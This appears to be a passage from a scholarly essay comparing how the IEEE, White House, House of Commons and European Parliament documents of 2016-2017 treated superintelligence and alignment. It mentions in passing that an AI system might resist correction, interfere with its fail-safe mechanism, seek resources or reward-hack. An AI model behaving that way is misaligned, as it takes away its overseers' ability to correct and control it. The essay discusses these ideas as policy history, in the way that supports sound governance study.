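These events are more useful than the NSTC's milestones because people inside the project could observe them directly, and each one leads to a definite response. Several AI companies later adopted policies based on a similar idea, requiring stronger safeguards once a model reaches a certain level of dangerous ability. But the committee did not give its boards the power to stop a project. In the United States, by contrast, researchers with federal funding generally need a review board's approval before they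 experiment on people.

The committee named DeepMind and Lucid AI as companies that had already set up boards. Google, which owned DeepMind, had not said who sat on its board, so outsiders could not judge whether the members were impartial.

In the same draft, the committee on design methods proposed stronger oversight for less dangerous systems. It wanted an independent, internationally coordinated body to check whether AI products met ethical criteria, both at release and as they changed afterwards, and it cited Andrew Tutt's proposal for an equivalent of the Food and Drug Administration for algorithms. Neither committee explained why an outside body should inspect a companion robot when the developer of a superintelligence could choose its own board.

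The safety committee also recommended designs that would lead to good outcomes "regardless of the moral fortitude of the research team". This recommendation is in tension with corrigibility. If operators can modify a system freely, its effects depend on what they want. But if the system refuses their harmful instructions, it may also refuse a necessary correction. The committee asked teams to minimise their reliance on virtuous operators, which allows for a compromise, but it did not discuss how much control operators should have.

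### Openness and the common good

The fourth issue was that future AI might change the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. The committee thought that such AI could bring unprecedented prosperity and transform global politics, but that a good result would require a concerted effort by AI researchers.

The IEEE chapter recommended that researchers share safety work across companies and countries, although commercial competition was making the field less open. It also recommended that institutions let researchers warn the wider AI community, without fear of retaliation, if their laboratory was not following the best safety practices. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, gave some employees of AI companies legal protection for raising such concerns. The IEEE committee had asked institutions to offer this protection voluntarily, but an employee who expects retaliation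 has more reason to trust a law than a voluntary policy.

The committee was less sure about openness in other AI research. It cited a 2016 paper in which Bostrom argued that sharing science and source code could increase competition just before advanced AI arrived, and tempt developers to skip any precaution that would delay them. But safety research can't always be clearly separated from other research. Christiano's 2017 work on learning from people's judgements, for example, contributed to both safety and commercial chatbots.

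Finally, the committee encouraged developers to adopt Bostrom's "common good principle", under which superintelligence should benefit all of humanity and serve "widely shared ethical ideals". Almost anyone can accept it because it does not specify whose interpretation of those ideals would prevail. It also offers no guidance to a laboratory that believes a less scrupulous rival is about to succeed.

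The committee addressed all these recommendations to developers and their institutions. It did not ask governments for laws or money, although Mallah had asked OSTP for research funding that summer.

### The separate chapter on embedding values

Another committee's chapter, on embedding values in autonomous systems, uses "value alignment" mostly for a different problem. The committee wanted designers to identify the norms of the particular community where a system would operate, build those norms into the system, and check whether people there found its behaviour compatible with them.

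*Ethically Aligned Design* described these norms as depending largely on the community and the task. For example, a robot in a hospital may need to keep a patient's information from visitors, while a robot in a family home may need to tell a parent what a young child is doing. The document also discussed "moral overload", which occurs when a system's norms conflict.

A system can follow local norms without being highly capable. The safety committee was concerned with what happens when a system gets better at pursuing an objective its designers specified badly. Knowing a community's norms would help designers write a better objective, but it would not make a system corrigible or stop it from seeking resources. Bourgon was the only person on both committees, though the committee on embedding values also included Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute.

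The chapters overlap most on human oversight. The committee on embedding values was concerned about achieving the right level of trust, and cited an experiment by Paul Robinette and colleagues in which a robot guided people during a simulated fire. All 26 participants followed the robot, although half had just seen it navigate badly. People may be just as slow to question a capable AI system. If so, an off button is of limited use even if the system never resists it.

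### The second draft

The first draft drew more than 200 pages of feedback, according to IEEE. The number of contributors grew from about 100 to more than 250, and the second draft, released in December 2017, covered over 120 issues.

Its authors also stopped using the term "artificial intelligence" for most purposes. In a passage reprinted by Explore AI Ethics (2017), they explained that the term was unnecessary for describing technologies meant to extend human intelligence, and that "autonomous and intelligent systems" would cover more fields. The chapter on general AI and superintelligence kept those terms in its title, and its four issues kept their order. But the committee reworded them:

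| Issue | First draft | Second draft |
|---|---|---|
| Unintended behaviour | More dangerous as systems optimise more complex objectives, with more autonomy and in more fields | More dangerous as systems act with more autonomy in more fields |
| Late changes | Adding safety to future, more generally capable AI may be difficult | Designing for safety may be much harder later in the design process |
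| Ethical and technical questions | More complex as systems become more autonomous and capable | More complex as systems become more capable |
| Scale of effects | Comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution | Not seen since the Industrial Revolution |

Most of the changes simplified the headings without withdrawing a claim. The second change matters more because the new wording applies to any engineered product, including a bridge or a car, so an engineer who doubts that general AI is possible could accept it. But the heading no longer suggests why highly capable AI might be a special case. The new first heading also omits objectives, the part of a system the committee thought designers were most likely to get wrong.

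IEEE's public message in 2017 was calmer than the chapter. In Inverse's *IEEE's A.I. Guidelines Will Usher in a World of Ethical Robots*, Konstantinos Karachalios, the head of IEEE's standards association, said agreement on how these technologies should support human values would help overcome "current sensationalism and fears". Computerworld's *IEEE launches ethical design guide for AI developers* quoted IEEE's wish to "move beyond both the fear and the uncritical admiration". Neither statement mentions superintelligence. The committee could have agreed that sensational stories were unhelpful, but it assumed in its advice that there was something to fear unless developers changed how they worked.

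### What the public said

IEEE's *EADv2 Feedback* contains about 70 submissions on the second draft. Groups from the University of Virginia, mostly engineering students, sent 16. Intel, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and GoodAI also responded. The sample is too unusual to show what engineers in general thought.

Emil Vlad, an engineer, commented on a recommendation in the chapter on superintelligence, apparently the recommendation to design for safety early. He thought it was good in theory but said companies often failed to design for safety early even with existing automated systems. He blamed managers more than engineers, because managers were responding to schedules, costs and competition. He proposed using law and economic measures to make companies pay for the health, safety and environmental costs of accidents.

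This objection exposes a weakness in the committee's approach. The committee wrote mainly as though developers lacked awareness or good habits, but a team that understands the danger may still lose an argument about a deadline. Vlad's remedy of making a company pay for accidents works only if the company survives and can afford the bill, which would not be true in the worst outcomes the committee had in mind.

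Vlad also suggested that designers of autonomous systems start from the safety rules for existing automation. He mentioned GAMAB, a railway engineering principle that requires a new system to be at least as safe overall as the one it replaces. Engineers can apply this test to a driverless train by comparing it with trains that have drivers, but general AI would have no comparable predecessor.

Vlad's views on values conflicted more directly with the committee's. He thought engineers should make AI systems as ethically neutral as possible, like a knife, and let users set the values and take most of the responsibility. The committee wanted good outcomes to depend as little as possible on the operators' virtue. His approach would make it easier to sell one system in countries with different norms, but a very capable system would then be as dangerous as its worst user.

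Other respondents disagreed about oversight. Ross Nippoldt, a software tester at Thomson Reuters, listed industries that had failed to regulate themselves, including banking and tobacco, and asked IEEE to recommend unbiased third-party checks. His comment was about the whole draft, but it applies to the safety committee's internal review boards. Karen Rivoire, who had worked in marketing and human resources, opposed more watchdogs and surveillance and wanted companies to empower every individual instead. She also asked for an end to images of robots taking over, because sustainability campaigns had shown that scaring people did not work.

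IEEE posted the submissions without replies, changing only the font and spacing. It said its committees were reviewing the comments as they updated their chapters.

### The 2019 edition

IEEE published what it called the first edition in 2019. None of its eleven chapters was about general AI or superintelligence. In the acknowledgements, IEEE said it could not include the work of three committees "for timing reasons": the one on general AI and superintelligence, one on autonomous weapons, and one on extended reality, which includes virtual reality. It wrote that it might publish their chapters later, in *Ethically Aligned Design* or elsewhere, once they had been reviewed and accepted. IEEE still listed Bourgon and Mallah as chairs of the general AI committee.

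The timing explanation is plausible, because IEEE also left out extended reality, which was much less controversial than autonomous weapons or superintelligence. But "timing" could mean that the committee was late, that the reviewers were slow, or that they disagreed about the text. Sven Koenig, who had written to OSTP that most experts thought superintelligence was decades away, had joined the executive committee by then. There is no evidence that he or anyone else opposed the chapter.

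Within a few years, IEEE published separate reports on the subjects of two missing chapters, extended reality and autonomous weapons. It does not appear to have published the third, on general AI and superintelligence. Bourgon and Mallah's advice therefore remained a draft, while the other committees' recommendations went into an edition that IEEE presented as a reference for engineers, teachers and policymakers.

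Some of the 2019 edition is still relevant to control. It recommends that governments and industry identify decisions that people should never delegate to machines, and adopt standards that ensure effective human control over those decisions. It also lists eight general principles, one of which requires creators to provide evidence that a system is effective and fit for its purpose. These rules would help with systems that stay within their assigned role, but they do not address how a system might behave if it became capable enough to evade them.

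### What reached the standards

The drafts had more influence through standards. The IEEE's *Executive Summary* for the second draft credits both drafts and the people behind them with inspiring a series of working groups, numbered from P7000 and open to anyone. The first three covered ethical concerns in system design, transparency and data privacy.

IEEE published the first of these as IEEE 7000 in 2021. A team that follows it identifies the people a system will affect, finds out what they value, ranks those values and turns them into requirements that engineers can trace through the design. This might have prevented the problem with the robot vacuum cleaner, because somebody would have asked the owner what she wanted. It also gives companies a way to follow the safety committee's advice about starting early. But good requirements do not guarantee that a system trained on data will meet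 them in unfamiliar situations.

IEEE 7009, published in 2024, covers fail-safe design for autonomous and semi-autonomous systems. IEEE wanted it to include ways to measure, test and certify a system's ability to fail safely, which is close to the committee's goal of graceful failure. Vlad had commented that stopping is not always safe. An aircraft's flight management system, for instance, has to keep working in some reduced form, so designers need to decide what counts as a safe failure for each product.

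A fail-safe mechanism is useful when engineers can tell that something has gone wrong and the mechanism works whatever the main system does. The committee was also worried about a working system that successfully pursues the wrong objective and has a reason to interfere with the mechanism. None of the standards projects that IEEE started in 2016 and 2017 specifically addressed that problem.

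## Why the documents reached different positions

People at the White House, the House of Commons and IEEE followed the same public debate and had all read *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, but they treated superintelligence very differently. Four explanations are plausible, and each makes a prediction:

| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Authorship | Specialists in the risk cover it more fully than officials who only consult them |
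| Cost | Authors are bolder when their words cannot affect budgets or regulation |
| Remit | Authors cover the risk only if their task includes it |
| Belief | Authors who think general AI is remote pay little attention to it |

Few of the authors explained their motives publicly, so most conclusions about motive are inferences from the texts and the authors' backgrounds. The explanations also overlap. For example, someone who believes in the risk is more likely to study it and to join a committee on it.

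### Authorship

Half the members of IEEE's safety committee worked for organisations concerned about long-term risk, and their chapter discusses the goal problem in more detail than any other document does.

The White House policy report, by contrast, came from a subcommittee co-chaired by Ed Felten and Michael Garris, a scientist at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, according to the National Science and Technology Council. Terah Lyons, an OSTP policy adviser, was its executive secretary. None of the three specialised in long-term AI risk.

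The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee had ten members and seven staff, who also covered many other areas of science policy, so it depended on its witnesses. Cath, Wachter and colleagues thought this partly explained why the MPs mostly set out experts' arguments and took few definite positions of their own (*Artificial Intelligence and the ‘Good Society’*, 2017).

Authorship better explains how detailed a document's discussion of superintelligence is than why the document discusses it at all. IEEE's organisers presumably thought superintelligence deserved a chapter before they set up a committee on it, and such a committee attracts people who study the subject. Non-specialists could also give strong warnings. Mady Delvaux, a former education minister of Luxembourg, wrote in a draft for the European Parliament in May 2016 that AI might one day threaten the survival of the human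 species.

The number of people who had to approve a text may have mattered as much as their expertise, because claims that some of them reject tend to be cut. IEEE let each committee write its own chapter. The policy report came from a subcommittee representing 20 departments and agencies, and the NSTC's technology committee then reviewed it. This explanation is an inference, but it fits what happened at IEEE in 2019, when the superintelligence chapter needed review and acceptance and did not appear, although IEEE attributed its absence to timing.

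### Cost

IEEE's volunteers could recommend almost anything, because nobody had to follow their advice. White House officials had more reason to be careful. In the policy report's summary, they advised policymakers to look for ways to reduce the burden of new rules that raised companies' costs or slowed useful innovation. Calling superintelligence a serious threat would have strengthened the case for the broad regulation they wanted to avoid.

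But this explanation does not fit the Commons committee. MPs on a select committee cannot spend money or make rules, and they often criticise the government, so they could have recommended alignment research at almost no risk to themselves.

*Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030*, published in September 2016, found "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind". A panel of 17 academics and industry researchers, chaired by Peter Stone of the University of Texas at Austin, wrote it for a long-running study based at Stanford University. The panel had no budget or regulator to worry about, so its members probably said this because they believed it. The NSTC cited the report for its history of AI.

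Concern about reputation may also have discouraged discussion of superintelligence. Graham Stringer MP apologised before asking witnesses about *Terminator*, although nothing he said at a hearing could commit the government to anything. An official who expects colleagues to laugh at a subject has a reason to avoid it, whatever the document's legal status. The IEEE chapter carried less risk of embarrassment because several of its contributors already worked on superintelligence for a living.

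### Remit

The Commons committee's recommendations closely follow its inquiry's questions about jobs, funding and ethics, which helps explain why none of them concerns general AI.

However, the committee chose those questions itself, and the MPs wrote that they had looked at AI "in the round", including harmful consequences that might need to be prevented. Their remit gave them a reason not to prioritize long-term superintelligence risk, but it did not stop them from reporting what Owen Cotton-Barratt had told them about it.

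Remit explains the White House's December report better than its October policy report. The December report had to cover the economy, and it left out the control of advanced machines. The October report set out to cover the questions that AI raised for society and public policy, which included superintelligence, and it did discuss the subject. But its remit didn't determine its conclusions, and the NSTC could have decided that the risk deserved much more attention.

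### Belief

The NSTC gave the remoteness of general AI as a reason for its position. Officials sometimes choose reasons for convenience, but the report's doubts are more likely to have been sincere because Ed Felten still held them later. In January 2018, when he no longer had an administration to defend, he doubted that there would be an intelligence explosion.

The explanation also fits the Commons report, since most of the MPs' witnesses thought general AI was very distant. It fits the IEEE chapter too, since several of its authors had chosen to work on the risk.

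But people who agreed about the date still disagreed about what to do. The forecasts Cotton-Barratt gave MPs also put human-level AI decades away, yet he already wanted more people to work on alignment. His view also depended on the belief that early research would be useful. Someone who thinks researchers can learn little until general AI exists will wait, even if they expect it fairly soon.

Later events are the best evidence that belief mattered. In 2023 the Commons committee and the updated federal research plan both mentioned existential risk, although the committee had no more power over the government than before and the plan was still not binding. By then, AI had improved and some leading experts had changed their minds. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, told the New York Times in May 2023 that he used to think machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more,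 and no longer thought so.

In 2024 the European Union went further and passed the AI Act, which is binding, despite the high cost of regulation. The Act's introduction mentions "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", and its rules require developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. By then ChatGPT had made the subject more respectable, so it is hard to tell how much of the shift came from a change in belief and how much from a lower risk of ridicule.

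### The White House research plan

The research plan is the hardest case to explain. The same administration published it on the same day as the policy report, and both documents described general AI as probably decades away. Beliefs about timing therefore cannot explain why the policy report said superintelligence should have little effect on current policy while the research plan made value alignment a research priority.

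If Jason Matheny wrote the paragraph on alignment, his background might explain the difference. He co-led the task force and had come from Bostrom's institute, while the leaders of the policy report's subcommittee had no similar background. Other officials kept the paragraph in 2019, after Matheny had left government. That is some evidence against this explanation, though weak, because keeping a paragraph takes less conviction than adding one.

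The plan could include alignment without giving any agency a new duty or taking money from another project, which also explains part of the difference. Cath and colleagues quote its statement that it "does not set policy" on AI research or use. But the policy report's recommendations were not binding either, so that report could have included the same list of research topics with few consequences.

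The groups' different remits seem to be the best explanation. The task force had to find questions worth studying, especially ones industry was unlikely to fund, and a question can be worth studying even if the danger is uncertain. The policy report was meant to advise the government on what to do in the near future. It could support research on a distant problem and still conclude that the problem was no reason to change policy.

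They did support such research, so the two documents are more consistent than they first appear. But their remit does not explain why they left badly specified goals out of their discussion of superintelligence. They knew about the problem, because they described the cleaning robot 24 pages later. They may not have seen the connection, or they may have thought readers would take the robot more seriously.

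### The European Parliament's revisions

The European Parliament provides an outside check, because its members (MEPs) changed a warning about superintelligence while the subject and legal status of their text stayed the same. The European Parliament's *Recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2016) was Delvaux's draft for the Legal Affairs Committee. It dealt largely with who should pay when a robot causes damage. The European Parliament's *Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017) is the version that the committee sent to the full Parliament in January. They differ in what they say about advanced AI:

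| Subject | Draft, May 2016 | Committee's version, January 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| When AI might surpass human intellect | "within the space of a few decades" | "in the long-term" |
| What might happen if people did not prepare | They might lose control of AI and of their own future, and might not survive | Not stated |
| Research on risks and opportunities | Programmes with short-term checks on their results | Research on possible long-term risks and opportunities |

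The shorter warning also appears in the European Parliament's *Civil law rules on robotics* (2017), a resolution MEPs adopted on 16 February by 396 votes to 123.

Delvaux's draft warned about the long-term danger but did not ask anyone to study it. In the final text, the committee removed the description of the danger, asked for research on long-term risks, and added that people must have control over intelligent machines "at all times".

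Several members had wanted to change the warning. *Activities of Kaja KALLAS related to 2015/2103(INL)*, on the MEP-tracking website Parltrack, lists an amendment by Kallas to delete it. Parltrack lists the same amendment under Marietje Schaake, another liberal. Neither entry gives a reason. Even Delvaux proposed an amendment, listed in Parltrack's *Activities of Mady DELVAUX related to 2015/2103(INL)*, to replace "within the space of a few decades" with "in a long-term perspective".

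Remit cannot explain these changes, because the text was about civil law throughout and Delvaux had still mentioned the survival of the human species. Cath and colleagues noted that the focus on liability reflected the EU's power to regulate it, and thought this narrow focus also allowed some more ambitious proposals. Legal force does not explain the changes either, because both versions could only ask the European Commission to propose a law.

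Concern for industry may have played a part. The committee added four statements to the introduction saying that definitions, rules or policy should not hold back innovation or research. But members who disliked regulation did not necessarily object to the warning. In Parltrack's *Activities of Angel DZHAMBAZKI related to 2015/2103(INL)*, the Bulgarian MEP proposes deleting the draft's plan for a European robotics agency and warns against regulating too early, but he keeps the reference to the survival of the species and only makes the danger sound less immediate.

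The committee had also received expert support for the warning in a study it commissioned from Nathalie Nevejans, a law lecturer at the University of Artois in France. In *European Civil Law Rules in Robotics*, Nevejans (2016) wrote that the draft's point about keeping control of AI was "worth reiterating", and suggested that the new agency identify and regulate dangerous areas of research. But she also thought that Western fears of robots could hamper the industry, and advised against the term "smart robot" partly for this reason.

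The committee kept the opening reference to Frankenstein's monster, although a European Parliament list of amendments shows that Eleftherios Synadinos, a Greek MEP, wanted to delete it. The committee therefore does not seem to have been trying to remove everything that sounded like science fiction. It did remove a promise that robotics and AI might eventually bring "virtually unbounded prosperity", so members may have objected more to extreme predictions, good or bad, than to frightening images.

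They may also have worried about looking foolish. The Luxembourg magazine Delano (2017) reported that sources in Brussels considered the draft far-fetched. Delvaux did not publicly give this as a reason for the changes. In her statement after the vote, she complained that other parties had refused to consider possible harm to jobs, but she did not mention the shortened warning.

### Near-term and long-term concerns

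Cath and colleagues compared the White House policy report, the Commons report and Delvaux's draft soon after they came out. They concluded that all three dealt adequately with various ethical, social and economic issues but had no overall political vision or long-term strategy. They linked the American approach to faith in innovation and free markets, and thought all three reports risked leaving too much responsibility for ethics to companies and citizens. They proposed setting up an independent international council on AI and data ethics and using human dignity as a guiding principle.

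Cath and colleagues used "long-term strategy" to mean deciding what kind of society people wanted AI to help create. Whether people could control a superintelligence is a separate question, and a government could follow Cath and colleagues' advice without funding any alignment research. Roberts, Cowls and colleagues (2021) again considered what kind of society each government had in mind when they later compared EU and US strategies in *Achieving a 'Good AI Society'*.

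One of Cath's co-authors, the Oxford philosopher Luciano Floridi, had already rejected the fear of superintelligence in a May 2016 essay for Aeon, where he wrote that true AI was logically possible but "utterly implausible". The researcher Kate Crawford raised a different objection, which does not depend on when general AI might arrive. In the New York Times that June, she called worry about superintelligence a distraction from the discrimination that existing systems were already causing. In July she co-chaired one of OSTP's five workshops, so officials could hear this criticism while preparing the policy report.

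Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues made a similar objection in March 2023, after the Future of Life Institute called for a pause in training the most powerful models. They wanted governments to focus on harms that companies were already causing, including the exploitation of workers and the concentration of power. A supporter of alignment research can accept that these harms are real and still think future systems will cause others.

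Other scholars have argued that the division is a mistake. In 2018 Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute described a dispute between "presentists" and "futurists" and proposed that they work together on measures that would make any AI more beneficial. He thought emphasising near-term AI would often be best because researchers and policymakers were more interested in it. This resembles the NSTC's approach, but it addresses concerns about superintelligence only if the near-term work includes problems that will also matter later, such as reward hacking.

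Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone argued in 2020 that "near-term" and "long-term" conflate four questions: how advanced the AI is, how soon its effects will occur, how certain they are, and how extreme they would be. A distant risk can be fairly certain, and an extreme risk can be close. The NSTC conflated these questions when it contrasted "longer-term speculative risks" with "less extreme risks already seen today". An official who did the same in 2016 could easily conclude that a distant risk was also too uncertain to plan for.

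Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas suggested in 2021 that the two camps could support the same policies for different reasons, an idea they took from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. AAAI and Bostrom had already done this in their responses to OSTP, where both asked for research on AI safety despite disagreeing about superintelligence. Such agreements are easiest when a policy requires little sacrifice. If a measure requires a lot and helps only if superintelligence is dangerous, the two sides have to settle their disagreement or vote on it.

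In 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested Crawford's claim about distraction in three survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. People who read headlines about AI destroying humanity became more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation. The experiments measured opinion, so long-term risks could still compete with other issues for officials' time and money. The 2016 documents show little sign of this, as they were mostly about near-term issues.
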